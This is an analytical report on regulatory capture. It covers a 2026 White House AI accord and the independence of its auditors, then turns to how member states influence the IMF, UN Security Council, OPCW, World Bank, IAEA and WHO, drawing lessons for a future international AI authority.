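On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an assessment by an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. The promises are voluntary. The accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

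Each company that signed the accord finds its own auditor. The government appoints no common auditor, and no testing method is required, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Since no public body is involved, the company would presumably pay the auditor too, and could hire a different one the following year. An auditor who reported a serious fault would therefore risk losing one of only six signatories as a client.

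The board committee could offer some protection if its members chose and dismissed the auditor, because the managers who built the model would then have less power over the person checking it. But the clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls only for the committee to oversee the auditors, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The committee is also part of the company, so a damaging report could stay internal.

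American public companies also pay their own financial auditors, but after the Enron scandal Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect those auditors and punish bad work. The accord has no equivalent, and some auditors have complained about this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest in the answer. Desai's firm, for example, sells accredited AI assessments, and strict standards for auditors would make it harder for cheaper firms to compete with it. The complaint is still plausible, because a company that can choose its auditor has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one.

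The accord doesn't count as the capture of an authority, because it didn't divert any public body's powers. It is closer to another outcome that one of Wei and colleagues' experts feared, in which self-regulation replaces law. It could also shape later laws. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accept that legislating the accord's steps may make sense as the technology develops. If that happens, the legislation will be based on rules that the largest developers wrote. Another expert had warned that big companies might want to make their existing practices compulsory, which would place little burden on them and force competitors to catch up.

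States have also turned to auditing, where the law can give a public official some control over the auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. In Illinois, SB 315 requires independent annual audits from 2028.

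A state that approves auditors can remove a bad one, which nobody can do under the accord. But approval achieves much less if a developer can pick the most lenient approved auditor, pay it directly and drop it after an unwelcome report. To prevent this, the state could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers. It could also require developers to justify any dismissal to a regulator.

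Some writers prefer private auditors to a government regulator because they expect the regulator to be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that officials in a central agency would find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do, even without corruption. But private auditors would also know less about a model than its developer, and if the developer paid them, they would also have a financial reason to defer.

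### Do the largest developers want rules to keep out rivals?

In October 2025, while he was still advising the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up fear of AI to capture regulators, and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. His suspicion is reasonable in principle. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that hasty AI laws make capture more likely, partly because the technology changes so quickly.

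The companies reply that the risks are real. Many scientists who have no frontier developer to protect agree, including Hinton and Bengio, who joined the October 2026 request for international containment standards. Their support shows that people can favour regulation without hoping to profit from it, though it doesn't show what motivates Anthropic or OpenAI.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed offered little support for Sacks's theory. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them downplayed it. One thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that developers weren't trying to protect their markets because they had not yet successfully commercialised their products. That second reason is now out of date, given Anthropic's revenue, and the large developers have much more to protect than they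 did at the time of the interviews.

Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Investors in AI start-ups would benefit from lighter rules, just as established developers might benefit from stricter ones. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how industries complain of capture to block regulation. Wei and colleagues cite a study of Boston in which the same complaint helped legitimise the deregulation of taxis and ride-hailing.

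A company may sincerely fear AI and still hope that regulation will hurt its competitors, so asking who bears the cost of the rules it supports is probably more useful than looking for its one true motive. If every developer had to buy an audit for $5 million a year, the expense would be less than 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up earning $20 million. Sacks's suspicion would look justified if the large developers argued for a rule like this and opposed any exemption for small firms, and much weaker if they supported duties that applied only to themselves. Even then, a fast-growing challenger would come under the rules just as it became a serious rival.

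Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Birhane and colleagues also note that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to found a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies, though he may not have been acting for OpenAI. This pattern doesn't fit well with either a wish to shut out rivals or sincere worry, since both would lead a developer to push for strict rules in private too. It suggests that many developers mainly want light rules for themselves, as most of the experts feared.

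Auditing is a more direct test of sincerity. A company risks little by supporting compulsory audits if it chooses the auditor. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if the law they backed required more than they already do and had the state choose their auditors and publish the findings.

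## How do member states bend international organisations to their interests?

Member states fund an international organisation, choose its head and decide how much its inspectors see, whereas a company usually has to influence its regulator from outside. Member states are also entitled to pursue their own interests within the organisation, so it can be hard to distinguish capture from diplomacy.

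### The levers

The most obvious way for member states to influence an organisation is through its funding. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after the members voted to admit Palestine. American law required the cut, which cost the agency about 22% of its budget, but the members did not reverse their vote. Donors can also steer an organisation without threatening it, by earmarking voluntary contributions for the projects they like.

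States also compete over who runs an organisation. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him. Anyone who wants to keep such a job has reason not to offend a state with a veto. Some posts customarily go to nationals of one country. The World Bank's members, for example, have always chosen an American as president.

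Governments can influence an organisation more quietly by seconding staff to it, which means lending them for a few years. The UN Charter forbids UN officials to take instructions from any government, but officials on loan expect to return to the ministry that lent them, which will decide on their next job. The patent examiners who favoured their future employers were in a similar position.

Governments also control most of the information that international bodies need. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, starts from what each government declares. To learn what a government has left out, it relies partly on other governments' intelligence services, which can choose which suspicions to share. The World Health Organization similarly depended on China for information about the new coronavirus in January 2020.

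### Control without a vote

All these methods can work without showing up in the voting record. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) defines informal governance as the systematic influence of unwritten rules and shared expectations that substantially modify or replace what a treaty says. It distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for instance by lobbying the head of the organisation. Structural power comes from having an attractive alternative to the organisation, especially if using it would hurt the other members.

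Structural power explains why weaker states put up with interference. A state that could do well alone can't credibly promise to obey a rule that badly damages its interests, and the other members lose a great deal if it leaves. Stone describes an unspoken exchange in which the powerful state takes temporary control when it cares intensely about a decision, while weaker states have more formal say in ordinary times than their strength would give them. The arrangement lasts only if something, usually bad publicity, stops the interference from becoming routine.

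The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, is Stone's main example. No single state can veto an IMF loan, but Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* that a weak Executive Board and a strong management preserve a back channel through which the United States controls the Fund. In a study for the IMF's evaluation office, Stone explains that management sounds out members informally before it brings a lending programme to the Board. Formal votes are therefore rare, and a search of them for American pressure would find almost nothing. CEPR's *The IMF’s Lost Influence in the 21st Century and Its Implications* cites an executive director who said the Board had held just 12 votes in its last 2,000 funding decisions.

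Some departures from the written rules serve members other than the strongest. In the journal issue that Stone introduces, Kleine argues that European Union governments bend their procedures mainly to help one another with political trouble at home. Morrison finds that the World Bank used to favour developing countries with seats on its board, but did so less after the United States and other donors informally pushed through reforms.

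Stone's account also complicates the definition of capture, which requires a lasting diversion of powers. The IMF may follow its rules for years between American interventions. But if the same state can take over whenever it cares enough, the diversion still counts as lasting, because the organisation is least independent in the cases where independence would be most useful.

An organisation's design affects how easily a state can interfere with it. Stone thinks courts and tribunals are the hardest to influence, because they must give legal reasons for their rulings, and that officials with broad discretion are the easiest. By that reasoning, the Director-General in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, who could exempt activities judged safe, would be an obvious target.

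### What a seat on the Security Council brings

The best statistical evidence on how a great power buys support comes from the UN Security Council. The Council has five permanent members and ten elected members, who serve two-year terms and can't stand for immediate re-election. A resolution needs nine votes, so at least four elected members must support it.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, studied American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They compared each country's aid in its years on the Council with its aid in other years. In simplified form, they estimated:

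ln(aid) = β × (on the Council) + country effect + year effect + other controls

The country effect controls for any permanent reason for favouring a country, and the year effect controls for worldwide rises and falls in aid. The estimate of β was 0.466. Since e^0.466 is about 1.59, a seat brought 59% more American aid, or around $16 million a year for a typical member. The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% range from roughly zero to 155%.

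The timing of American aid to Security Council members is more persuasive evidence than the average increase. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Council. Members received essentially no extra aid in the quietest third of years and nearly 170% more in the busiest third. Countries campaign for seats years ahead and can't know which crises they will vote on, so this pattern is hard to explain unless the aid was tied to the value of their votes. Aid also rose in the year a country won election and fell almost to its old level after the term ended. It would probably have continued if the country had simply become better known or friendlier to Washington.

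Evidence that the United States also used UN agencies is weaker. UN development aid rose by 8% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 53% in the busiest years. Kuziemko and Werker trace the rise mainly to UNICEF, the UN children's agency, whose heads had all been American since 1947. Its aid to Council members rose by 63% in the busiest years. But of their fifteen estimates, covering five agencies in three kinds of year, this was the only one that was statistically significant at the usual level, and chance alone could easily produce one such result. Kuziemko and Werker also point out that donors earmark some of these funds, so the United States may have been directing its own money.

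*Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) examined World Bank projects using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. Temporary members of the UN Security Council received more projects, even after controlling for economic and political differences, but the size of the loans did not change.

Neither study examined how the members voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, did so with a record of 36,550 votes on 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. They separated members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year from those that disagreed at least once, and compared both groups with countries that were not on the Council:

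| Source of money | Always voted with the United States | Disagreed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| US aid | 42% more | No significant change |
| IMF loans | 51% more | No significant change |
| World Bank loans | 51% more | No significant change |

For the World Bank, the difference between the loyal and disloyal members could itself be due to chance.

Dreher, Lang and their colleagues propose that powerful states use international organisations for "dirty work". American voters and politicians may object to aid for an unfriendly government, but few follow the lending decisions of the IMF or the World Bank. The paper reports that the United States gave its own aid to cooperative allies and steered multilateral loans to cooperative countries that were politically distant. Ecuador, under a president critical of Washington, served on the UN Security Council in 1991 and 1992 and mostly supported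 American positions on Iraq. The United States cut its own aid to Ecuador during those years, but World Bank money, which had risen from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, was still $173 million in 1991.

Doubts remain about whether the money influences votes. A new government might both vote with Washington and adopt policies that lenders like, without trading votes for loans. Dreher and Lang's team control for how closely each country votes with the United States in the UN General Assembly, which reduces this problem, but they concede that they can't rule it out. Nor can anyone observe how a member would have voted without the money. Kuziemko and Werker add that governments usually settle a resolution before the vote, so unanimous votes may conceal hard bargaining.

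Chance is a less serious worry. *Foreign aid funnel?* gave countries invented but plausible terms on the Council and checked how often these produced effects as large as the real ones. This largely confirmed the earlier findings. The money's effect on the countries that receive it is less clear. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had claimed that it leaves temporary members worse off politically and economically, but *Misplaced Blame* (Bashir and Lim, 2013) found that the data did not support this.

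There is strong evidence that the United States rewards useful votes, and reasonably good evidence that it does so through the World Bank and IMF. However, the studies measure favours at the margin, and most lending to most countries was unrelated to the Security Council.

### Removing the head of the chemical weapons watchdog

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies that states destroy their chemical weapons. The members unanimously gave him a second term, due to run until 2005. In early 2002 the United States began a campaign to remove him, accusing him of financial mismanagement and of demoralising his staff. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, because OPCW inspections there would have weakened the American case for war.

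A motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the organisation's Executive Council in March. The United States then obtained a special conference of all the members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count towards the two-thirds majority, so the votes of about a third of the members were enough to remove him. The United States paid roughly 22% of the budget, and governments with no complaint against Bustani had to weigh his job against the possible loss of the organisation's largest contributor.

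Bustani appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside his dismissal. It held that the independence of international officials protects the organisations as well as the individuals, and that member states may not end an official's fixed term simply because they have lost confidence in him or her. It awarded Bustani his lost salary and €50,000 in moral damages.

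The ruling came fifteen months after Bustani's removal, and he did not return to the post. The OPCW had to pay the damages, although the United States had led the campaign to remove him. A penalty that falls on the organisation is unlikely to deter a state that wants to remove an official.

The dismissal of one head doesn't prove that the United States captured the OPCW. Capture implies a lasting diversion, so the evidence would have to show that later heads changed their decisions to suit Washington. They had reason to be careful, but a head who avoids a subject in advance leaves much less evidence than a dismissal does.

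### Adjusting the numbers at the World Bank

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments used the rankings to attract investors. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities, and in September 2021 the firm reported that staff had changed data under pressure from their superiors.

A draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their country's ranking, and the Bank was negotiating a capital increase in which China's support mattered. According to WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, chief executive Kristalina Georgieva and aides to the president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed staff to find ways to raise China's score. The staff changed how they treated several Chinese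 laws and regulations, and the published report ranked China 78th again. WilmerHale also found that improper changes to the 2020 edition made Saudi Arabia the most improved economy in place of Jordan, but it found no evidence that the president's office was involved in those changes.

Georgieva, who was head of the IMF by the time the findings appeared, said she fundamentally disagreed with those about her. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the 2018 edition, said Georgieva had never pressured him to change data. In October 2021 the IMF's Executive Board concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in office. The World Bank had already discontinued the report.

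If WilmerHale's account is right, China's complaints were enough to make World Bank officials change the data at a time when the Bank wanted China's support. WilmerHale didn't show that China asked anyone to falsify a figure. The officials were anticipating objections, as Stone describes at the IMF, but in this case they altered data that outsiders took to be technical. This habit would be especially dangerous in a body that tests AI models, where a modest change in method can turn a failing result into a pass.

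### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the resolution. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials said that the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had given a pretext for the attack with a biased report and made the agency a partner in it. They also complained that he hadn't condemned the attack, and Iranian media accused the agency of passing information to Israel.

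Grossi replied that his report was factual and that the decision to attack was political and made for other reasons. He said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. While the fighting continued, he also told interviewers that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb.

That last statement suggests he was not working for Iran's enemies. His report also dealt largely with traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which the agency had been asking Iran to explain since about 2019. Iran's complaint is stronger against the Board than against the inspectors, because the Board consists of governments, and those that drafted the resolution chose its timing. A state that wants to justify force can use an honest technical finding to do so, whether or not the people who made the finding agree.

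Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in early July 2025, and the inspectors left. In late August, Britain, France and Germany started the process for restoring UN sanctions. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on steps towards new inspections, but the sanctions took effect again later that month. In November, the IAEA's Board demanded prompt information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. By the end of 2025, inspectors had visited undamaged sites but not the bombed enrichment plants. The agency could no longer verify a stockpile it had estimated at about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

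A state can gain leverage over an international organisation simply by accusing it of being captured. Iran's accusation gave it a reason to shut the inspectors out, whether or not it believed the accusation, and the agency could not compel Iran to readmit them.

### A body led by the United States and China

Both countries would have the structural power Stone describes, since either could leave an AI treaty and resume training at home. Both would also control much of the information the authority needed, because most leading developers are theirs. A Director-General who needed both governments' approval for a budget or a second term would have a strong incentive not to show either government unwelcome test results.

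The largest difference from the IMF is that the authority's two leading members, the United States and China, would be rivals. Stone expects informal influence to be shared and negotiated where no single member dominates, and a Chinese official would scrutinise any favour to an American laboratory. This rivalry should protect the authority against serving one of the two alone, but it offers little protection against a trade in which the United States accepts an exemption for a Chinese project and China accepts one for an American project. Neither would have a reason to expose the other, and other countries would still have to obey the ban.

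The Security Council studies apply less directly. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the two leading states would initially hold the only seats on the governing council, so there would be no temporary members whose votes could be bought. If the council later added rotating seats, those votes would become worth buying, possibly with advanced chips or access to AI models. China might not behave as the United States has. According to *Strategies of a Rising Power* (2025), research is inconclusive on whether Beijing rewards Security Council members in the same way.

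Iran had no veto on the IAEA's Board when the agency inspected it. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would be both the main subjects of inspection and the main judges of the results. If one expelled the inspectors, the other could do little except threaten to leave too, and that threat would work only while both still wanted the treaty.

Some smaller members would have more leverage than most borrowers have at the IMF. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments judged that the two leaders were running the authority for their own benefit, they could threaten to withhold these machines and chips, which neither leader can quickly replace.

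## Did the WHO defer to its member states in the early weeks of COVID-19?

In January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had to judge how dangerous a new virus was using information that the Chinese government controlled. An AI inspectorate could easily be in the same position, dependent on one government for information. Donald Trump later accused the WHO of colluding with China to hide the outbreak. The WHO's defenders replied that it had no power to force China to share information, and that it had to praise China publicly to get any data.

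### What the WHO could do without China's consent

*COVID-19* (2021) is the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an inquiry led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. It describes the deadlines in the International Health Regulations (2005), which bind almost every state. A government must assess an urgent health event within 48 hours of detecting it. It then has 24 hours to notify the WHO if the event meets at least two of four conditions: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it poses a significant risk of international spread, and it poses a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

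The WHO may act on press reports or tips without waiting for a government to notify it. It may ask the government concerned to verify them, and that government must send a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO may share what it learns with other governments in confidence. If an outbreak is already public knowledge, it may also publish its own information after consulting the affected state, whether or not that state agrees.

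The Director-General can also declare a public health emergency of international concern, which in 2020 was the highest level of alert the Regulations provided. He must consider an expert committee's advice, and the affected state may present its case to the committee, but the decision is his. The recommendations that follow are advisory, and governments that ignore them face no penalty.

The WHO can't enter a country or take samples there without the country's permission, and it can't compel anyone to hand over patient records. In January 2020 it was therefore far freer to speak than to investigate.

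### From the first notice to the genome

On 30 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notices leaked. The WHO heard of the outbreak the next day by three routes. Its Beijing office saw a bulletin on the Wuhan health commission's website, its headquarters found a translated press report on ProMED, an open disease-alert service, and Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask for information.

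None of these was a notification from China. In its first timeline, published in April, WHO (2020) nevertheless said that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cases, which readers could take to mean that it had told the WHO. In the June replacement, WHO (2020) says that its Beijing office found the commission's statement online.

The WHO asked China for details on 1 January, repeated the request on 2 January and received information about 44 cases on 3 January. The Independent Panel dates the formal request for verification to 3 January, so it isn't clear that China's reply was late. On 5 January the WHO alerted all governments and reported in a public notice that preliminary information from China contained no evidence of significant transmission between people.

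China took longer to share the virus's genome, although its scientists had decoded it quickly. Other countries needed the genome to develop tests and to confirm that their patients had the same disease. The Associated Press's *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020) reconstructed the delay from interviews, internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. The Wuhan Institute of Virology decoded the full genome by 2 January, and two more government laboratories did so by 5 January. But on 3 January the National Health Commission forbade laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission.

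Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai, which also had the sequence by 5 January, published it on 11 January without waiting for the government laboratories. The three government laboratories published their own sequences within hours, and the authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory the next day. The Associated Press estimated that about 600 people caught the virus in the week or so between the third government laboratory sequencing it and publication. Some scientists it interviewed thought the wait reasonable, because a wrong sequence would have done harm. Rivalry between researchers to publish first probably caused part of the delay.

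### The emergency declaration and the joint mission

Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. On 14 January Maria Van Kerkhove, an epidemiologist at the WHO, told reporters that limited transmission between people was "certainly possible". Hours later the WHO tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of transmission between people. The same day, China's top health official told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic, but the public heard nothing of this for six days (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days*, 2020).

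The WHO's regional office tweeted on 19 January that there was evidence of limited transmission between people, before Beijing had announced any. A Chinese expert confirmed it on national television the next day. A small WHO team then visited Wuhan for two days. It learned of a cluster of infections among more than a dozen doctors and nurses but did not get the data that would have shown how those cases were connected.

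An Emergency Committee of 15 experts met on 22 January and on 23 January, the day Wuhan went into lockdown. The members split evenly on whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and several thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, accepted the lack of a recommendation and did not declare an emergency. He could have declared one without the committee's support, as he did over mpox in July 2022, when most of the committee advising him was opposed.

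Tedros flew to Beijing with senior colleagues and met President Xi Jinping on 28 January. They agreed that an international team of scientists should go to China. On 30 January the committee reconvened and advised that the outbreak now qualified as an emergency, and Tedros declared one. By then there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

The committee recommended no travel restrictions. The United States announced a ban on most foreign travellers from China the next day, and by 23 March, 174 countries and territories had travel restrictions of some kind, according to *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. The WHO's advice suited China's economy, but the agency usually gives this advice, because the Regulations discourage unwarranted restrictions so that governments aren't punished for reporting outbreaks. Scholars still disagree about whether the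 border closures broke the Regulations.

The international team had to wait until 9 February for China's final approval, twelve days after the meeting with Xi. The mission began on 16 February, more than six weeks after the WHO first asked for information, and worked until 24 February with a Chinese official as co-leader. Its leaders reported that much of the world was not ready to do what China had done to contain the virus.

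### What officials said in private

The recordings contrast sharply with what the WHO was telling the public:

| When | In internal meetings | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Van Kerkhove: "We're going on very minimal information" | The 5 January notice relays China's finding of no significant transmission |
| Mid-January | Michael Ryan, head of emergencies, wants to "shift gears" and press China harder | The WHO thanks China for sharing the genome "immediately" |
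| 28–29 January | An official doubts whether the Beijing trip will produce any data | Tedros calls China's level of commitment "incredible" |
| February | Van Kerkhove lacks the detail to say which measures have worked | Tedros says China's measures are slowing the virus |

The February remarks come from later recordings described in PBS's *Recordings reveal WHO's analysis of pandemic in private*. In another meeting, Gauden Galea, then head of the WHO's China office, complained that Beijing was giving his staff information only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television.

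The recordings have limits as evidence. The Associated Press chose the extracts. To protect its sources, it could not give the WHO the recordings or transcripts, so WHO officials declined to answer questions about them. China's foreign ministry called the report totally untrue, according to KFF's (2020) summary of a Reuters story. But the complaints come from several officials over several weeks, and they fit the dates in the WHO's timeline.

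### Deference, or the price of access?

The WHO may have deferred to China because it depended on China. The best evidence for this is that it treated a weaker country more harshly. In September 2019 it publicly rebuked Tanzania for withholding details of a suspected Ebola outbreak, eleven days after first hearing of the case, whereas it went eight weeks without rebuking China. Ryan raised the comparison with colleagues in January, saying that the WHO had to be consistent and that what was happening in China "would not happen in Congo".

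The decisions of 14 and 23 January also fit this reading. A polite speech does very little harm to other countries, but governments were using the WHO's statements about transmission to decide how worried to be. The tweet of 14 January correctly reported what China had found, but omitted that the WHO's own staff thought they had far too little data to judge. Without that context, "no clear evidence" sounded reassuring.

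The praise may instead have been tactical. The recordings suggest that staff debated how to press China without losing access or getting Chinese scientists into trouble. Two outside experts told the Associated Press that if the WHO had confronted China, it might have stopped sharing information altogether, and one of them, Adam Kamradt-Scott, thought China could have expelled the WHO. He still believed that Tedros had gone too far and damaged the organisation's credibility.

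Several of the WHO's actions are hard to explain if it was simply serving China. It alerted every government on 5 January, published guidance for hospitals a week later and announced the Thai case. Galea insisted that the WHO could not let China approve information before other countries saw it. The regional office's tweet of 19 January also went further than Beijing had by then.

Money doesn't explain much either. The United States was the largest donor, giving about $450 million a year, so if funding had determined the WHO's judgement, the WHO should have favoured Washington. In February, WHO scientists worried about Japan's handling of the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with thousands of people quarantined on board, but the WHO also avoided criticising Japan in public. This suggests that the WHO was generally reluctant to embarrass influential states, rather than especially loyal to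 China.

If the WHO praised China to win its cooperation, it gained little. China admitted the joint mission, but detailed data remained scarce throughout February. The important disclosures in January mostly followed pressure from elsewhere. State media announced the new virus only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it on 8 January, the government laboratories published the genome after Zhang did, and the teleconference about preparing for a pandemic took place the day after Thailand's case became public. The timing of these events within a week doesn't prove that outside pressure caused China's actions, but the Associated Press's sources say the events embarrassed or jolted officials.

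In March 2021, after a joint study of the virus's origins, Tedros said publicly that the international team had struggled to get raw data, and he called for more work on the possibility of a laboratory accident. That July, China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase of the study. The rejection supports the view that confrontation in the early weeks would have backfired, although the origin of the virus was a much more sensitive subject than patient data.

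In January 2023, by contrast, Ryan said that China's figures understated the deaths from its latest wave of infections, and ten days later China disclosed nearly 60,000 deaths in hospitals, far more than it had previously admitted. A government can therefore respond to criticism by releasing data as well as by withholding it, and officials in January 2020 could not reliably predict which would happen.

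The most plausible account combines the two readings. WHO officials started with a defensible tactic, since they had few other ways to get information, but kept using it when it began to weaken their warnings to everyone else. That is a serious fault, but well short of capture. Trump's claim that the WHO helped to hide the outbreak is hard to reconcile with the fact that its officials were privately demanding the missing data. The WHO's problem was more a lack of information than bias, and China kept it uninformed mostly by disclosing little.

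### Taiwan and the United States

The WHO's treatment of Taiwan is better evidence of lasting Chinese influence. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan is not a member of the WHO. Taiwan attended the annual World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

Taiwanese officials later said that they had warned the WHO of transmission between people in their email of 31 December, because it mentioned that patients were in isolation. The WHO replied that the email did not mention transmission and that Taiwan had only asked for information. Both statements are accurate. Doctors isolate patients when they fear contagion, but the email did not state that the disease was spreading between people. The email probably did little to alert the WHO, which had learned of the outbreak from two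 other sources the same day.

Exclusion did leave Taiwan without the ordinary channels for asking questions and sharing what it learned. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, notes that Taiwan and Hong Kong had both announced by 1 January that they would screen arriving travellers. Other governments might have learned from Taiwan's caution. WHO officials are right that member states decide who may attend, but this means China can use its influence over the members to keep out a government with useful information, without corrupting any official.

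The United States pressured the WHO much more openly. Trump had praised China's response in January, but on 18 May 2020 he sent Tedros a list of allegations and demands, and within two weeks he announced that the United States would leave, as KFF Health News' *Trump Cited False And Misleading Claims In Announcing U.S. Would Cut Ties* reports. He accused the organisation of an "alarming lack of independence" from China, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Timeline*, and the United States formally notified the UN in July. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021.

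Some of the American criticism was fair, since members had good reason to ask why Tedros kept praising a government that was withholding data. But the American threat to withdraw the WHO's largest contribution was also an attempt to influence it, and withdrawing the money would have made the WHO more dependent on its other members, including China.

### The Independent Panel's verdict

In its May 2021 report, the Panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before Tedros declared one. It also thought the WHO could have told governments to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise, because respiratory infections usually spread that way. Ryan had defended the early warnings by pointing out that there are millions of cases of atypical pneumonia every year (Michigan Public, 2020). The Panel acknowledged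 that it had the benefit of hindsight, but the WHO could have met the Panel's standard with the information it had at the time, by making a different assumption about what the missing data might show.

The Panel was more critical of the rules than of the people, and said it did not want to assign blame. It called the Regulations "a conservative instrument" that constrained rapid action, and contrasted their slow, confidential steps for verifying a report with the speed of online disease surveillance. Its interim report, four months earlier, was more pointed, saying Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January. China's foreign ministry disputed this, according to CKPGToday's *Panel: China, WHO should have acted quicker to stop pandemic*.

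The Panel's findings on February limit how much harm anyone can attribute to deference. Most governments did very little after the emergency declaration of 30 January, and many waited until their own hospitals were filling up. The Panel called February "a lost month". Declaring the emergency a week earlier would have helped the few governments that were paying attention, but the others would probably not have acted any sooner.

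The Panel's proposals would have considerably changed the WHO's relationship with its members. They would have let the WHO publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without any government's approval, and given its experts standing visas, a right to samples and access to sites at short notice. The Panel also wanted more secure funding for the WHO and a single seven-year term for the Director-General, who would then not need governments' votes for a second term.

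### What has changed since

The member states amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them in September 2025. The main change is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". This doesn't solve the problem the committee had in January 2020, when several of its members wanted a milder warning than the existing one. The member states have not given the WHO the powers of entry that the Panel proposed, so it still can't send inspectors to a country that refuses them.

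The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it is not yet in force. States can't sign it until they adopt its annex on sharing pathogens, which is unfinished. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and now hope to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The dispute is about what governments should get for sharing their data. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), despite its title, concerns a treaty that has not yet been signed. It explains that richer countries want scientists to have quick, easy access to genetic sequences. Many poorer countries waited for vaccines in 2021 while others bought several doses per person, and they want guaranteed supplies in return. Some propose a database open only to users who sign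 contracts with the WHO. The agreement would ask participating manufacturers to make about 20% of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as donations.

Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators were still discussing in September 2026 what a government must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen. The WHO's response to COVID-19 in January 2020 depended on that duty.

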